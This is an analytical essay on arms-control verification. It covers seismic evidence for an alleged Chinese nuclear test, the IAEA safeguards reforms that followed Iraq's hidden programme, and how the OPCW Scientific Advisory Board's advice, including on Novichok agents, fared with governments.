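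In October 2025 President Donald Trump said the United States would start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" because other countries were doing so. On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He also said that China had prepared for tests with yields of hundreds of tons and had used decoupling to conceal its activities, Michigan Public (2026) reported. China denied this. *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026), a paper from the Japanese research institute JIIA, reports that China also accused Washington of inventing a pretext to resume testing.

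Another US official, Christopher Yeaw, later said the event had a magnitude of 2.75. Brumfiel (2026) reported in *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* that a station in Kazakhstan about 450 miles (720 km) from Lop Nur had recorded it. The CTBTO confirmed that its network had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart. But it can currently identify events consistent with a nuclear test only if they are equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. Both events were far below that level, so the data were not enough to determine their cause with confidence.

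The 1981 Nevada formula gives a rough idea of why magnitude alone cannot settle the matter. For an explosion that nobody had muffled:

log₁₀(yield in kilotons) = (2.75 − 3.92) ÷ 0.81 ≈ −1.44

This is a yield of about 36 tons. If harder rock raised the magnitude by 0.4, as in the earlier example from Kazakhstan, the yield would be only about 12 tons. A cavity that cut the apparent yield tenfold would raise these estimates to about 360 and 120 tons. The formula comes from much larger explosions and may not hold well at this size, but the estimates show that the American account is physically possible. A small earthquake or a chemical explosion could have the same magnitude.

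The locations do not help much either. The CTBTO's published coordinates for the two events are almost 60 km apart, which may mean the events were separate or may reflect the difficulty of locating such weak signals. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, a study by the Washington research centre CSIS, found nothing conclusive. Stations inside China might have recorded the events more clearly, but the State Department had complained in 2020 that China was blocking the CTBTO's access to its seismic sensors, according to *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, an analysis by the Polish institute PISM.

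If the treaty had been in force, 30 members of the Executive Council could have sent inspectors, who would have had to arrive within a week of the request. Inspectors are still practising, and Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026) describes an exercise in Namibia in November 2026 with about 250 experts from more than 60 countries. But until the treaty enters into force, states can conduct such an inspection only if the host agrees.

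How much this gap matters depends on what a country could learn from small tests. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats* argues that very low-yield tests would be of little military value to the United States, Russia or China. This is persuasive for tests of a few tons or less, but a 2002 US National Academy of Sciences table reproduced in the paper weakens the argument for tests of hundreds of tons. According to the table, an experienced nuclear power could use tests between 10 tons and 1–2 kilotons to prove compact weapons of that yield and partly develop the first stage of a thermonuclear weapon. It could conceal some of these tests, but would be unlikely to conceal larger ones.

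The association, which campaigns for the treaty, suggests that the nuclear powers agree on voluntary checks in the meantime. Neutron detectors placed close to an experiment could show whether it had produced a self-sustaining chain reaction, which the ban forbids, but governments would have to allow the detectors into some of their most secret sites. The United States is also trying to improve detection from a distance, and set off chemical explosives underground for this purpose on 30 September 2026 (The Straits Times, *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear*, 2026).

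### How much the expert group explains

Political events outside the GSE created the opening for the treaty. A protest movement in Kazakhstan helped close the main Soviet test site, and Moscow announced a testing moratorium in 1991. The US Congress imposed one in 1992 over President George H. W. Bush's objections, and President Bill Clinton extended it in 1993 and decided to seek a treaty. States without nuclear weapons had unusual leverage because the NPT was up for renewal in 1995 and many of them wanted a test ban in return. American negotiators still demanded strong verification, but Johnson notes that they no longer asked for the unattainable.

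*Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2019) argues that the GSE helped to keep the idea of a test ban alive when governments had little interest in one. That is plausible but hard to test. There is better evidence that the group saved time once negotiations began, since the diplomats took over much of its station list and its working data centre. Experts on the other three technologies had no twenty-year group of their own, yet they designed their networks in about two years. They relied on the GSE's general design and on experienced members such as Marshall, but their speed suggests that a working prototype and a few trusted experts can make up for a lot of missing preparation.

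Technical preparation did much less to secure ratification. The US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48, although American negotiators had won all their essential demands on verification. Opponents cited the unfinished monitoring system and doubts about maintaining warheads without testing. More than 90 per cent of the system is now in place, and it works better than its designers expected. The United States has still not ratified the treaty, and in October 2025 it cast the only vote against an annual UN resolution supporting it.

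## Iraq's hidden programme and the rewriting of safeguards, 1991 to now

In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council asked the IAEA to oversee the dismantling of Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. Its resolution gave inspectors far more access than any safeguards agreement did. The agency had been inspecting Iraq under the NPT for years without detecting the programme.

Some of the secret work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a nuclear research centre where the IAEA had inspected two research reactors and a fuel laboratory. In other buildings there, which its inspectors had never entered, Iraqi scientists had separated plutonium and used electromagnets to enrich uranium. Rosenthal and colleagues, who reconstructed the reform of safeguards from IAEA records, also list larger secret sites around the country, including a uranium conversion plant, two electromagnetic enrichment plants,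 a gas-centrifuge plant and a plant for developing and making weapons. Not all of these were operating yet.

Material accountancy did not detect the weapons programme because Iraq left the secret work out of its declarations. Iraq properly declared the uranium ore concentrate it had bought from Niger and Portugal, and did not misuse it. It produced more than 100 tons of concentrate at home for the weapons programme. Under the 1972 model agreement, full accounting began only once uranium was pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched, so the IAEA received no information about this domestic supply. More precise measurements at the declared plants would not have revealed it.

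The agreement also dealt mainly with nuclear material. Iraq did not have to report the workshops that made magnets and centrifuge parts, and foreign suppliers did not have to report selling it specialised equipment. A state did not have to submit the design of a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived, so Iraq could build most of an enrichment plant before it had to tell the IAEA. Iraq still broke its agreement by hiding nuclear material, but the agreement allowed it to keep many of the most revealing signs secret.

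At least one government had suspicions about the enrichment plant at Tarmiya before the war. A tip to the IAEA would probably not have helped, because the agency would have needed much stronger evidence to justify a special inspection. The first post-war team received a briefing on Tarmiya, but its sources told it to look for centrifuges, which was the wrong technology.

After Iraq, safeguards specialists began to distinguish between the correctness and the completeness of a state's declaration. A declaration is correct if the material it lists is present in the stated amounts. It is complete if it lists all the nuclear material and activities that it should. Iraq's figures for its imported concentrate were correct, but its declaration was very incomplete. The IAEA had always had a duty to check both, but had put almost all its effort into correctness.

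### How environmental sampling works

The IAEA first used environmental sampling in Iraq. The method works because processing uranium or plutonium almost always releases microscopic particles, which settle on nearby surfaces and are very hard to clean away completely. An inspector wipes a wall or a piece of equipment with a clean cloth and seals it in a bag. A laboratory then searches the cloth for uranium and plutonium particles. A mass spectrometer, which sorts atoms by weight, measures the mix of isotopes in each particle, and analysts compare the result with what the state says it did there.

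It matters that the laboratory can measure single particles. About 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that enrichment concentrates. Suppose a cloth picks up 999 particles of natural uranium and one equally large particle enriched to 60 per cent:

average = (999 × 0.7 + 1 × 60) ÷ 1,000 ≈ 0.76 per cent

An analyst who measured the whole cloth at once might overlook a difference that small, but it would be hard to miss when measuring the particle alone. A state that had declared only natural uranium would then have to explain the particle. There could be an innocent explanation, for example that it arrived on second-hand equipment.

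Plutonium particles can also reveal dates. One isotope, plutonium-241, has a half-life of about 14.3 years and decays into americium-241. Chemical separation removes the americium, which then builds up again at a known rate. Ignoring the americium's own much slower decay:

americium atoms per remaining plutonium-241 atom = 2^(years since separation ÷ 14.3) − 1

The ratio is about 0.05 after one year, 0.10 after two and 0.16 after three. If an operator had separated plutonium only once, all of it should be the same age.

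In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, all in one campaign. Samples of the plutonium and swipes from the equipment gave strong evidence of several campaigns, but they did not show how much plutonium was missing. To find out, the IAEA wanted to examine two apparent waste stores that the United States had identified in satellite images. North Korea called them military sites and refused, even after the agency formally demanded a special inspection. In 1993 the Board found North Korea in breach of its agreement and reported it to the Security Council, which could not get inspectors into the sites either.

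South Africa, which joined the NPT in 1991, cooperated much more. It let inspectors go wherever they asked, and in 1993 it disclosed that it had built and dismantled six nuclear weapons. The inspectors found no sign that its inventory of nuclear material was incomplete. In both countries, the IAEA's ability to judge whether the inventory was complete depended heavily on access that the host could grant or refuse.

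### Programme 93+2

In September 1992, IAEA Director General Hans Blix asked SAGSI, the agency's standing advisory group, how to detect undeclared activities without raising costs. In April 1993 the group recommended environmental sampling, wider reporting by states and more use of public information. It also suggested borrowing the rules for managed access from the new chemical weapons treaty. Some members hoped that better detection of secret plants would allow fewer routine inspections of declared ones.

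Many governments on the Board liked the general direction but wanted to know what the measures would cost and whether they were legal. Germany doubted that sampling was reliable and worried about creating an "international police force". In December 1993 the secretariat therefore presented a plan for a two-year study, called Programme 93+2 after its starting year and its length. A manager and six task officers ran it with help from the agency's legal and external relations staff. They studied new sources of information, wider access, closer work with national accounting offices and the cost of existing safeguards.

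The programme also organised field trials of environmental sampling in 12 countries, and specialised laboratories analysed the results. By February 1995 the secretariat had concluded that sampling was a powerful way to look for undeclared activities at or near a nuclear site. It reached no final conclusion about sampling over longer distances, where air or water might carry traces from an unknown plant.

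The lawyers had to decide which measures existing agreements already allowed. Spain leaned towards the view that the IAEA's duty to check completeness implied the powers needed to do it. Egypt wanted a narrower reading. The secretariat was also cautious, because each safeguards agreement is a contract between the agency and a state, and the agency cannot reinterpret it alone. In May 1995 the secretariat divided the measures into two parts. The table below gives the main examples, including details the secretariat added in 1996.

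| | Part 1: existing authority | Part 2: new authority |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Early plant designs and records of past production | Uranium mines, and research and manufacturing without nuclear material |
| Sampling | Places inspectors could already enter | Other places |
| Visits | Unannounced routine inspections at agreed strategic points | Other buildings on a nuclear site, and places elsewhere |

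This division let the agency start on Part 1 while governments argued about Part 2. The Board had confirmed in March 1995 that safeguards should cover both correctness and completeness, and in June it let the Director General go ahead with Part 1. The trials had probably helped with sampling, since the agreements allowed new techniques only if they had been shown to be technically feasible.

The trials did little to settle other objections. Canada took part but remained unsure of the legal basis for wider access. Brazil pointed out that one of its plants bought equipment from at least a hundred companies, and said no country would accept inspections of them all. Between February and May 1995 the secretariat dropped its request for information about commercial, industrial and military activities near nuclear sites. The United States also wanted states to report dual-use equipment, but the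 secretariat removed explicit mention of it before submitting its draft agreement to the Board in 1996. These cuts reflected what governments were willing to disclose, and nobody had shown that the information would be useless.

### What Committee 24 kept and cut

The United States wanted the Board to approve the draft in June 1996. After twelve hours of debate, the Board instead created Committee 24, which any IAEA member could join. Government delegates met in four sessions between July 1996 and April 1997, and the Board approved their text, the Model Additional Protocol, on 15 May 1997.

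States with significant nuclear industries agreed to report on every building at a nuclear site, on mines and on research that involved no nuclear material. They were more protective of manufacturers. The draft would have required states to report the annual production and capacity of factories making specified nuclear equipment, but the final text requires the "scale of operations". About half of the listed manufacturing activities concern enrichment, one of the main gaps exposed in Iraq. For exports, the committee used a list that states had already adopted for voluntary reporting in 1993. The draft had included beryllium, tritium and boron-10, which also have non-nuclear uses, but the final lists contain no dual-use items. The IAEA does not systematically verify the reported exports.

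Several governments said their constitutions or laws limited what they could demand from private companies. In some cases, such as reports on private research, the committee therefore required only "every reasonable effort". This made the protocol easier to accept, but left some room for a state to claim it had tried without supplying the information.

**Access to undeclared places.** The delegates agreed that the IAEA would not "mechanistically or systematically" verify the new declarations. They gave inspectors different rights in different places:

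| Place | When the IAEA can ask for access |
|---|---|
| Anywhere on a nuclear site, and mines or other declared places with nuclear material | Selectively, without a specific doubt |
| Declared research or manufacturing sites without nuclear material | To resolve a question or an inconsistency |
| Elsewhere in the country | To resolve a question or an inconsistency, by taking environmental samples |
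| Decommissioned nuclear facilities | To confirm that they are decommissioned |

Brazil and China had wanted to allow access only in cases of inconsistency. The word "question" stayed in the text, so inspectors can follow up a doubt before they can show that two pieces of information conflict. The provision in the first row closed the gap at Tuwaitha, where inspectors could not enter the building next door. An undeclared plant elsewhere is still a harder case, because the IAEA first needs a reason to look there.

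The European Union had proposed 24 hours' notice for all these visits, while the secretariat wanted no notice for other buildings on a site that inspectors were already visiting. The final text normally requires 24 hours' notice, but generally allows two hours' notice for those buildings.

The new safeguards rules included managed access, an idea from the chemical weapons treaty, although some governments had opposed borrowing from that treaty because it was new and dealt with a different industry. A host state may ask for managed access to protect commercial secrets, stop sensitive nuclear knowledge from spreading, or meet safety and security rules. The arrangements must still let inspectors do what is necessary to give credible assurance that the place has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

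The protocol's rules on environmental sampling closely follow the technical evidence. Inspectors can take samples at a specific location, a method that had done well in the trials. Wide-area sampling was still unproven, so the delegates postponed it until the Board approves the technique and its procedures.

Field trials could not settle which states had to accept the rules. As in 1970, states without nuclear weapons did not want to carry the burden alone. Rosenthal and colleagues doubt that the Board could have reached consensus without commitments from the five nuclear-weapon states. The United States offered to accept the whole protocol except where national security was directly involved. Britain and France offered measures connected with activities in non-nuclear-weapon states, including access for inspectors. Russia and China made similar offers but without the access. India, Pakistan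 and Cuba insisted that the protocol should not apply to states like them, and about three-quarters of their statements in the committee were about this.

High-level politics also mattered. Rosenthal and colleagues cite the researcher Oliver Meier, who wrote that Germany dropped its economic objections only after President Clinton telephoned Chancellor Helmut Kohl. The US Department of Energy funded their review, which may explain its emphasis on American leadership, but Meier's account suggests that the emphasis is at least partly right.

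### Did reform need a shock?

Mayhew's *Proactive or Reactive* compares the Additional Protocol with three later attempts to improve safeguards. The protocol was clearly a reaction to Iraq and North Korea. Delegates at a 1990 NPT conference had drafted, but not formally adopted, recommendations for stronger safeguards before either case came to light. Mayhew thinks some measures might have followed without a shock, and attributes the success of the 1990s to a combination of political support, technical work and constant consultation.

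Mayhew also argues that Committee 24 kept political statements to a minimum. This is true of much of its work on the text, but the long argument over who should accept the protocol was plainly political. The records omit many private negotiations, so they probably make the process look more technical than it was.

The 2005 reform of the "small quantities protocol" is the strongest evidence that reform does not need a shock. States with little or no nuclear material could sign this protocol, which suspended most safeguards requirements. Under the standard text of 1974, the IAEA could not inspect such a state and did not receive an initial report of its material, so it had no way to check that the state qualified. In May 2005 the Director General explained this weakness to the Board and proposed either abolishing these protocols or adopting a stricter text that restored initial reports and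 the right to inspect. The Board chose the stricter text that September, after informal talks and a seminar about costs. No state had been caught exploiting the gap, and some governments discussed whether to act before one was.

This case shows that a clear technical explanation can sometimes be enough. But the change was small and mainly affected states with few nuclear activities. It was also partly due to Iraq, where scientists had used small exempted quantities of material in secret research. Existing protocols did not change automatically, and in June 2025, 13 states still had the 1974 text. The IAEA says it can no longer draw a safeguards conclusion for them.

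Another of Mayhew's cases, "integrated safeguards", is more mixed. Once the Additional Protocol existed, the secretariat wanted to combine its measures with the older inspections rather than simply add them on top. If the IAEA found no diversion and no sign of undeclared activity in a state, it could reduce some routine checks on less sensitive material. The Board accepted the framework in 2002 with little argument. This reform did not need a new shock because it offered states lower costs and followed directly from the one they had just made.

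### Committee 25

The Board tried to repeat the committee process in 2005. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani nuclear scientist, had admitted in February 2004 to running an illicit network that sold nuclear weapons technology. A week later President George W. Bush proposed a special IAEA committee on safeguards and verification. The Board approved the committee in June 2005 and gave it two years to make recommendations. Many members attached conditions because they did not want it to duplicate SAGSI's work or reopen what Committee 24 had decided.

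Committee 25 had no draft to negotiate. The secretariat offered ideas for more laboratory capacity, better satellite imagery and more information about nuclear purchases. Delegates complained that they had not had time to study them. Some suggested working groups on the technical issues, but others blocked them. The secretariat later supplied two papers with a total of 17 proposals, then reorganised the list at the committee's request. In February 2007 the chairperson announced that members could not agree on the wording of a single recommendation.

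Mayhew calls Committee 25 a proactive reform and blames its vague purpose and the political climate for its failure. The 2005 NPT conference had just gone badly, the US invasion of Iraq had deepened distrust, and developing countries resisted new obligations and costs. These are good explanations, but the classification is questionable because the exposure of Khan's network was also a serious shock. Committee 25 is therefore better understood as evidence that a shock is not enough to produce reform. Committee 24 could finish in nine months because it began with a complete draft, five years of study and a problem that most governments agreed on.

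### The dispute over state-level safeguards

The secretariat handled the "state-level concept" differently. The idea was to plan inspections around a country's nuclear activities and capabilities as a whole, instead of applying the same checklist at every plant of a given type. It grew out of integrated safeguards, and the secretariat had used the name since 2004. In September 2012 the IAEA's General Conference asked for a report on it. When the Board discussed the report a year later, many members had questions, and some objected that the secretariat had moved ahead of them.

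The complaint had some basis. The Board had accepted country-specific planning in 2002, but only as part of integrated safeguards, and the secretariat now thought the concept applied to every state with a safeguards agreement. It held six technical meetings with members between January and July 2014. In its *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), the IAEA then promised that the concept would create no new rights or obligations. By that time inspectors were using tailored plans in 53 states. The secretariat could change its internal methods without a new treaty, but it still had to persuade governments that tailored plans were not discriminatory.

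Its later procedure tries to do this with common technical standards. Analysts map the routes by which a state could obtain material for a weapon and estimate how long each would take. They class a route as near-term if it would take two years or less, medium-term if two to five, and long-term if five or more. They give more attention to shorter routes and those involving more sensitive material. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that the agency had used this procedure to prepare or update plans for 45 states. For almost all of them, the expected number of field visits and inspections stayed the same or fell. That should reassure governments about the burden, but it does not show how likely the plans are to find a secret plant.

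Iraq in 1991 is the clearest example of what inspectors can find when a state cannot refuse them. The Additional Protocol gives inspectors some of that access in peacetime, but only where a state has accepted it and they are able to work. By 30 June 2025, 144 states had an Additional Protocol in force, including 138 with comprehensive safeguards agreements. Another 47 had safeguards agreements but no protocol in force. In Iran, the IAEA (2026) reports that inspectors stopped all field verification in February 2026.

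## Chemical weapons verification and its Scientific Advisory Board, 1980 to now

The managed access rules that the IAEA adopted in 1997 came from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force on 29 April 1997. Governments had been working on the treaty in Geneva since 1980. They wanted to ban an entire class of weapons, and checking the ban would require sending inspectors into private factories.

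Chemical plants are hard to verify because the same reactors and ingredients can be used to make weapons or pesticides. Inspectors have to find out what a plant has produced without learning the company's trade secrets. Governments, laboratories and companies worked on this problem separately, rather than through a standing group like the GSE, and sent their results to the negotiators.

### Laboratories and trial inspections

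Finnish chemists made one of the longest efforts to develop verification methods. VERIFIN, an institute at the University of Helsinki, grew out of a research project that began in 1973. Finland gave negotiators its methods for sampling and analysis in a series of "blue books", and presented the thirteenth to the Conference on Disarmament (1988).

A standard way to identify a chemical is to combine two instruments. The first sends the vaporised sample through a long, thin tube, where compounds travel at different speeds and come out separately. The second, a mass spectrometer, breaks each compound into charged fragments and sorts them by weight. The analyst then compares the pattern of fragments with a library of known compounds. This works well for compounds in the library, but others are much harder to identify.

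A treaty also needs several laboratories that reach the same answer, because a mistaken result could lead to a false accusation. In a "round-robin" test, laboratories analyse matching samples and compare their findings. The Conference on Disarmament's *Letter dated 19 June 1992 from the Permanent Representative of Finland* (1992) introduced a report on one such test, which used samples made to resemble those from a military site. The Finnish methods remained in use after the negotiations, and according to the OPCW's *SAB Chair Foreword to VERIFN Workshop on Analysis of Chemical Warfare Agents*, an updated version was meant to guide the "designated laboratories", the outside laboratories that the OPCW approves to analyse its samples.

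Governments also practised inspections. Canada's *Systems study international verification organisation* (1987) examined what staff and resources an inspectorate would need, and concluded that this was hard to estimate without trial inspections. By March 1989 the United States, the Soviet Union, Sweden, Hungary, Italy and Brazil had held mock inspections of their own chemical plants, as Lewis (1989) reported in *Procedures Tested for a Chemical Arms Ban*. EER Systems, a contractor for the US arms control agency, later analysed more than 40 national trials at military and civilian sites.

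In these trials, governments inspected plants on their own territory. The trials could show how long an inspection took and which documents a company wanted to protect, but they were weaker evidence that inspectors would catch a determined cheat, because the hosts had no reason to hide anything. The Italian research institute IAI found the trials useful for improving the treaty's provisions on confidential information, which became a separate annex.

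Industry also influenced the rules more directly. Experts from chemical companies joined many national delegations, according to The Trench's analysis *Constructive ambiguity, or the insertion of science review in the CWC*. Companies had good reason to help write the rules, because badly designed ones could expose trade secrets and interrupt production.

### Lists, declarations and two kinds of inspection

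The treaty bans any toxic chemical that someone makes or keeps for use as a weapon, whether or not it appears on a list. Lawyers call this the general-purpose criterion. Inspectors cannot routinely check what every chemical is intended for, so most of the checking is based on three lists in the treaty, called schedules.

| Category | What it covers | Main limits in the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Known warfare agents and their closest precursors | A state may hold no more than 1 tonne in total, for permitted purposes such as research |
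| Schedule 2 | Other toxic chemicals and precursors with limited commercial use | States declare plants above 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical |
| Schedule 3 | Chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as hydrogen cyanide | States declare plants above 30 tonnes a year |
| Other organic chemicals | Most other carbon-based products | States declare plants above 200 tonnes a year, or 30 tonnes if the chemical contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine |

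States declare their plants to the OPCW's staff, the Technical Secretariat. Inspectors then make routine visits to some of them to check the declarations. The Secretariat chooses among plants in the last category partly at random, giving more weight to those whose products are more relevant to weapons.

Declarations can be incomplete even when nobody is cheating. In 2010 Denmark found that a pharmaceutical company was using a nitrogen mustard, a Schedule 1 chemical, as an intermediate in making a drug. The SAB searched for similar cases and found 87 processes patented since 1940 that used nitrogen mustards in this way. But a patent does not prove that anyone uses the process, and the SAB would have needed the manufacturers' licence files to learn which processes were in use in each country.

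Article IX provides challenge inspections for suspicions that routine visits cannot resolve. Any member state can ask the OPCW to inspect any place in another member state, which has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members, or 31, vote against it within 12 hours. Under the CTBT, by contrast, an inspection can start only if that treaty's own council votes for it.

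Under managed access, the host can cover equipment or switch off computers. It can also ask inspectors to test samples only for scheduled chemicals and the substances they break down into. This limit on testing protects a company's formulas, but it could hide a new weapon that is not on the treaty's schedules.

### A board that advises through the Director-General

France proposed a scientific advisory council in 1987, arguing that new technology could make the verification rules outdated. The Trench explains that the proposal survived partly because it was vague enough for delegations to interpret in different ways. Their disagreements resurfaced after 1993, when the commission preparing the OPCW failed for four years to agree on terms of reference. One question was how to divide authority between the Director-General and the member states. Once the treaty was in force, governments faced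 a deadline, and they adopted the terms in December 1997. The board first met in September 1998.

Under Article VIII, the Director-General runs the board, appoints its members and can set up temporary working groups on particular questions. These groups can include outside specialists, and they produced six final reports between 2014 and March 2026.

After each session the board publishes a report, and the Director-General often sends the Executive Council a written response. Documents listed on the OPCW's *Scientific Advisory Board* page suggest that the response usually takes between one and three months. The board also writes a longer review of science and technology for the conference that reviews the treaty every five years. When the board started, the OPCW's budget covered travel to only one meeting a year, and the OPCW still asks governments for voluntary contributions for the board's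 work.

This arrangement gives the scientists more freedom than the GSE had, because they do not represent governments and can publish advice that governments dislike. Outsiders can read that advice, unlike most of what SAGSI has told the IAEA. But the SAB advises governments that already have a treaty and can leave it as it is, whereas the GSE gave its station lists to diplomats who needed a network for the treaty they were writing. The Director-General can change how the Secretariat works or ask scientists to study a problem, but only a member state can propose a change to the schedules.

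### What became of the board's advice

In its first years, the Scientific Advisory Board gave one of its clearest answers, on how to treat the salts of scheduled chemicals, but governments did not act on it. Some scheduled chemicals can exist either as a "free base" or, after reacting with an acid, as a salt. The two forms are generally about equally toxic, and in water they turn into each other depending on acidity. But the negotiators had listed the salts of some chemicals and not of others. In 1998 most board members recommended treating both forms alike.

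Government experts declined to support this recommendation in 2000 and again in 2004. A 2011 Secretariat paper suggests one reason. If the schedules covered all salts, declarations would increase most for Schedule 3 chemicals, which have many industrial uses. The board repeated its recommendation in the OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* (2012), 14 years after first making it. The chemistry had not changed, but following the advice would have burdened governments and companies rather than the OPCW.

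**Laboratories for medical samples.** The board had more success with a task that the Secretariat could do itself. In 2013 the OPCW supported a United Nations investigation of chemical attacks in Syria. The laboratories had to quickly analyse far more samples than in their regular tests. Investigators also needed more laboratories that could find traces of chemical agents in blood and urine. In the OPCW's *Verification* (2015), a working group on verification set up in 2013 called for a network of such laboratories as a high priority.

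By September 2018 the OPCW had a list of laboratories designated for this work, which OPCW (2019) cites. The board deserves only part of the credit, because its advice supported a project already under way. The Secretariat had been running practice exercises since 2009, and Syria had made the need obvious.

The 2015 group was more critical of how the Secretariat handled information. It found that different units analysed verification data separately, the main information system had shortcomings, and staff made little use of public sources. The group wanted analysts to combine declarations, inspection results, satellite images and public sources. It also suggested visiting the government offices that compile declarations. These visits might eventually have allowed fewer plant inspections.

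At least part of this problem remained in 2026, eleven years after the first report. The OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a later working group's report, recommends software to turn old and new declarations into machine-readable text and store them in a searchable database. The Secretariat apparently still could not search all its declarations this way, though it may have made other improvements in the meantime.

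Several governments had studied drugs that act on the brain and might knock people out without killing them. Some officials saw a use for these drugs in law enforcement, for which the treaty permits toxic chemicals. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic into a Moscow theatre to end a hostage siege, and more than 100 hostages died.

In 2011 the SAB explained why calling such chemicals "non-lethal" is misleading. Pharmacologists divide the dose that kills half of test animals by the dose that works on half of them, and a high ratio suggests a safe medicine. But a doctor can control each patient's dose, whereas a gas spreads unevenly. If the ratio is 10, one person may be only just affected while someone across the room breathes in ten times as much and receives a deadly dose. People also vary in their sensitivity, and results from rodents may not apply to humans.

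The board said in 2012 that it could take the technical discussion no further unless someone supplied information on particular chemicals, and it advised the Secretariat to develop ways of detecting them. The legal question remained with governments, which decided in December 2021 that using these chemicals in aerosol form was inconsistent with the treaty's exception for law enforcement. The Director-General later credited the board's advice on the subject (OPCW, 2022). The board had explained the danger a decade earlier, so the delay was not due to a lack of scientific knowledge. The OPCW's *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board at its Thirty-Eighth Session* (2024) shows that in May 2024 the board was still only considering a working group on these chemicals.

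Governments sometimes use the board's advice without taking a joint decision. The board advised on which tear gases and similar riot control agents states must declare. CBW Events reports that, at the 2018 review conference, New Zealand said it would use only riot control agents that met the treaty's definition and had the board's endorsement.

### Novichok agents before and after Salisbury

The board's advice on Novichok nerve agents is harder to judge. In the 1990s, Vil Mirzayanov, a former Soviet defence scientist, wrote about the Soviet chemical weapons programme. In December 2008 he published a book with what he said were the chemical structures of these agents. He claimed some might be more toxic than VX, one of the deadliest nerve agents on Schedule 1.

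The SAB discussed the claims in April 2011. The OPCW's *Report of the Sixteenth Session of the Scientific Advisory Board* (2011) records that members knew of no confirmation or peer-reviewed study. They asked whether any state had declared Schedule 2 chemicals of this kind, and the Secretariat had no record of any. Other structures in the book were not on any schedule. The Secretariat could not have used declarations to find plants making those, because states do not have to name the chemicals made at plants in the "other" category. The board urged the OPCW to learn more about such compounds.

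In its 2012 review, the board again said it had too little peer-reviewed information to assess the agents. It did not recommend reviewing the schedules, as OPCW noted before the 2013 review conference, and stressed that the general-purpose criterion already covered every possible chemical weapon. This was legally correct, but it did not help a laboratory identify an agent it had no reference data for. The review also warned that inspectors could not analyse unscheduled chemicals on site, and called this a weakness in detecting any return of chemical weapons.

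The board was right not to confirm Mirzayanov's claims about Novichoks, which it could not check. But it could still have advised the Secretariat to prepare by collecting reference data and developing methods of analysis, as it did for chemicals that act on the brain.

Governments that knew more did not necessarily want to discuss it. In a leaked cable, the US State Department (2009) told American delegates to avoid substantive discussion of Mirzayanov's book at the Australia Group, an informal forum of countries that coordinate export controls. The cable does not concern the OPCW, and there was a legitimate worry that publicity would help others make the agents. But an advisory board that depends on published research struggles to assess a programme that governments keep secret. The board's caution could also be misused. The Russian International Affairs Council later published a commentary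 that cited the board's finding of "no confirmation" and played down claims about the agents.

On 4 March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Britain said it was highly likely that Russia was responsible, which Russia denied. Britain asked the OPCW for a technical assistance visit, and an OPCW team independently collected blood and environmental samples. Several designated laboratories confirmed that the chemical was the one Britain had identified, although the OPCW did not call it a Novichok (Kelle 2022, *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*).

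The Director-General then asked the SAB to review new types of nerve agent, and in May 2018 asked member states for information. Only Russia publicly acknowledged replying, and it sent papers and patents that were already public. The board found inconsistent chemical structures in the literature and no verifiable data on toxicity, treatment or detection. Even so, in July it advised governments to consider changing the schedules.

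The published evidence had improved very little since 2012. The main changes were that someone had used such an agent, laboratories had confirmed its structure, and the Director-General had asked the board a direct question. This suggests that the lack of peer-reviewed data was not the only obstacle to earlier action.

The board could not propose the change itself. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands jointly proposed it on 16 October 2018, and Russia submitted its own package of five additions on 30 November. The Secretariat evaluated both. On 14 January 2019 the Executive Council accepted the joint proposal by consensus. Russia dissociated itself from the decision but did not block it. The Council rejected the Russian package in February, largely because the Secretariat found that one of the five additions did not meet the criteria for Schedule 1.

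Under the treaty, any member state then had 90 days to object. In April Russia objected to the first decision and Burundi to the second, which sent both proposals to the full conference of member states. Russia revised its package, and in November 2019 the conference adopted both proposals together by consensus. They took effect in June 2020 and were the first such changes since the treaty came into force.

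Kelle describes this as a rare moment of cooperation in a badly divided organisation. The Secretariat's technical evaluation seems to have helped, since it gave governments a reason to reject one part of the Russian package without rejecting all of it. Adopting the decisions together probably mattered at least as much, because each side could get chemicals it had proposed onto the list.

The new lists soon proved incomplete. After the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned in August 2020, OPCW-designated laboratories found an agent that combined features of several newly listed chemicals but was not itself on any schedule. The treaty still banned its use as a weapon, but a plant making it would not have faced the checks that apply to scheduled chemicals. Kelle therefore wants governments to reaffirm the general-purpose criterion rather than rely only on longer lists. The SAB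 also asked for a workshop on the chemicals added in 2019, and was still asking for one in May 2024.

### Why nobody has requested a challenge inspection

No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, although governments have repeatedly accused each other of breaking the treaty. Part of the reason is that negotiators first thought of these inspections as dramatic measures of last resort with a high political profile, as Cooper (1990), technical adviser to the British delegation, recalled in *Inspections on Request*. A government that requests one is publicly accusing another state, and if inspectors find nothing, the accused can say it has been cleared.

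The requesting state also has to name a place. Britain had strong evidence about the poison used in Salisbury, but that evidence did not show which building in Russia to inspect. Even if Britain had known the address, it might have had to reveal how it knew. The inspected state might have moved the evidence before inspectors got in, and until June 2020 it could have tried to limit their tests to listed chemicals, which did not include most of the alleged Novichoks.

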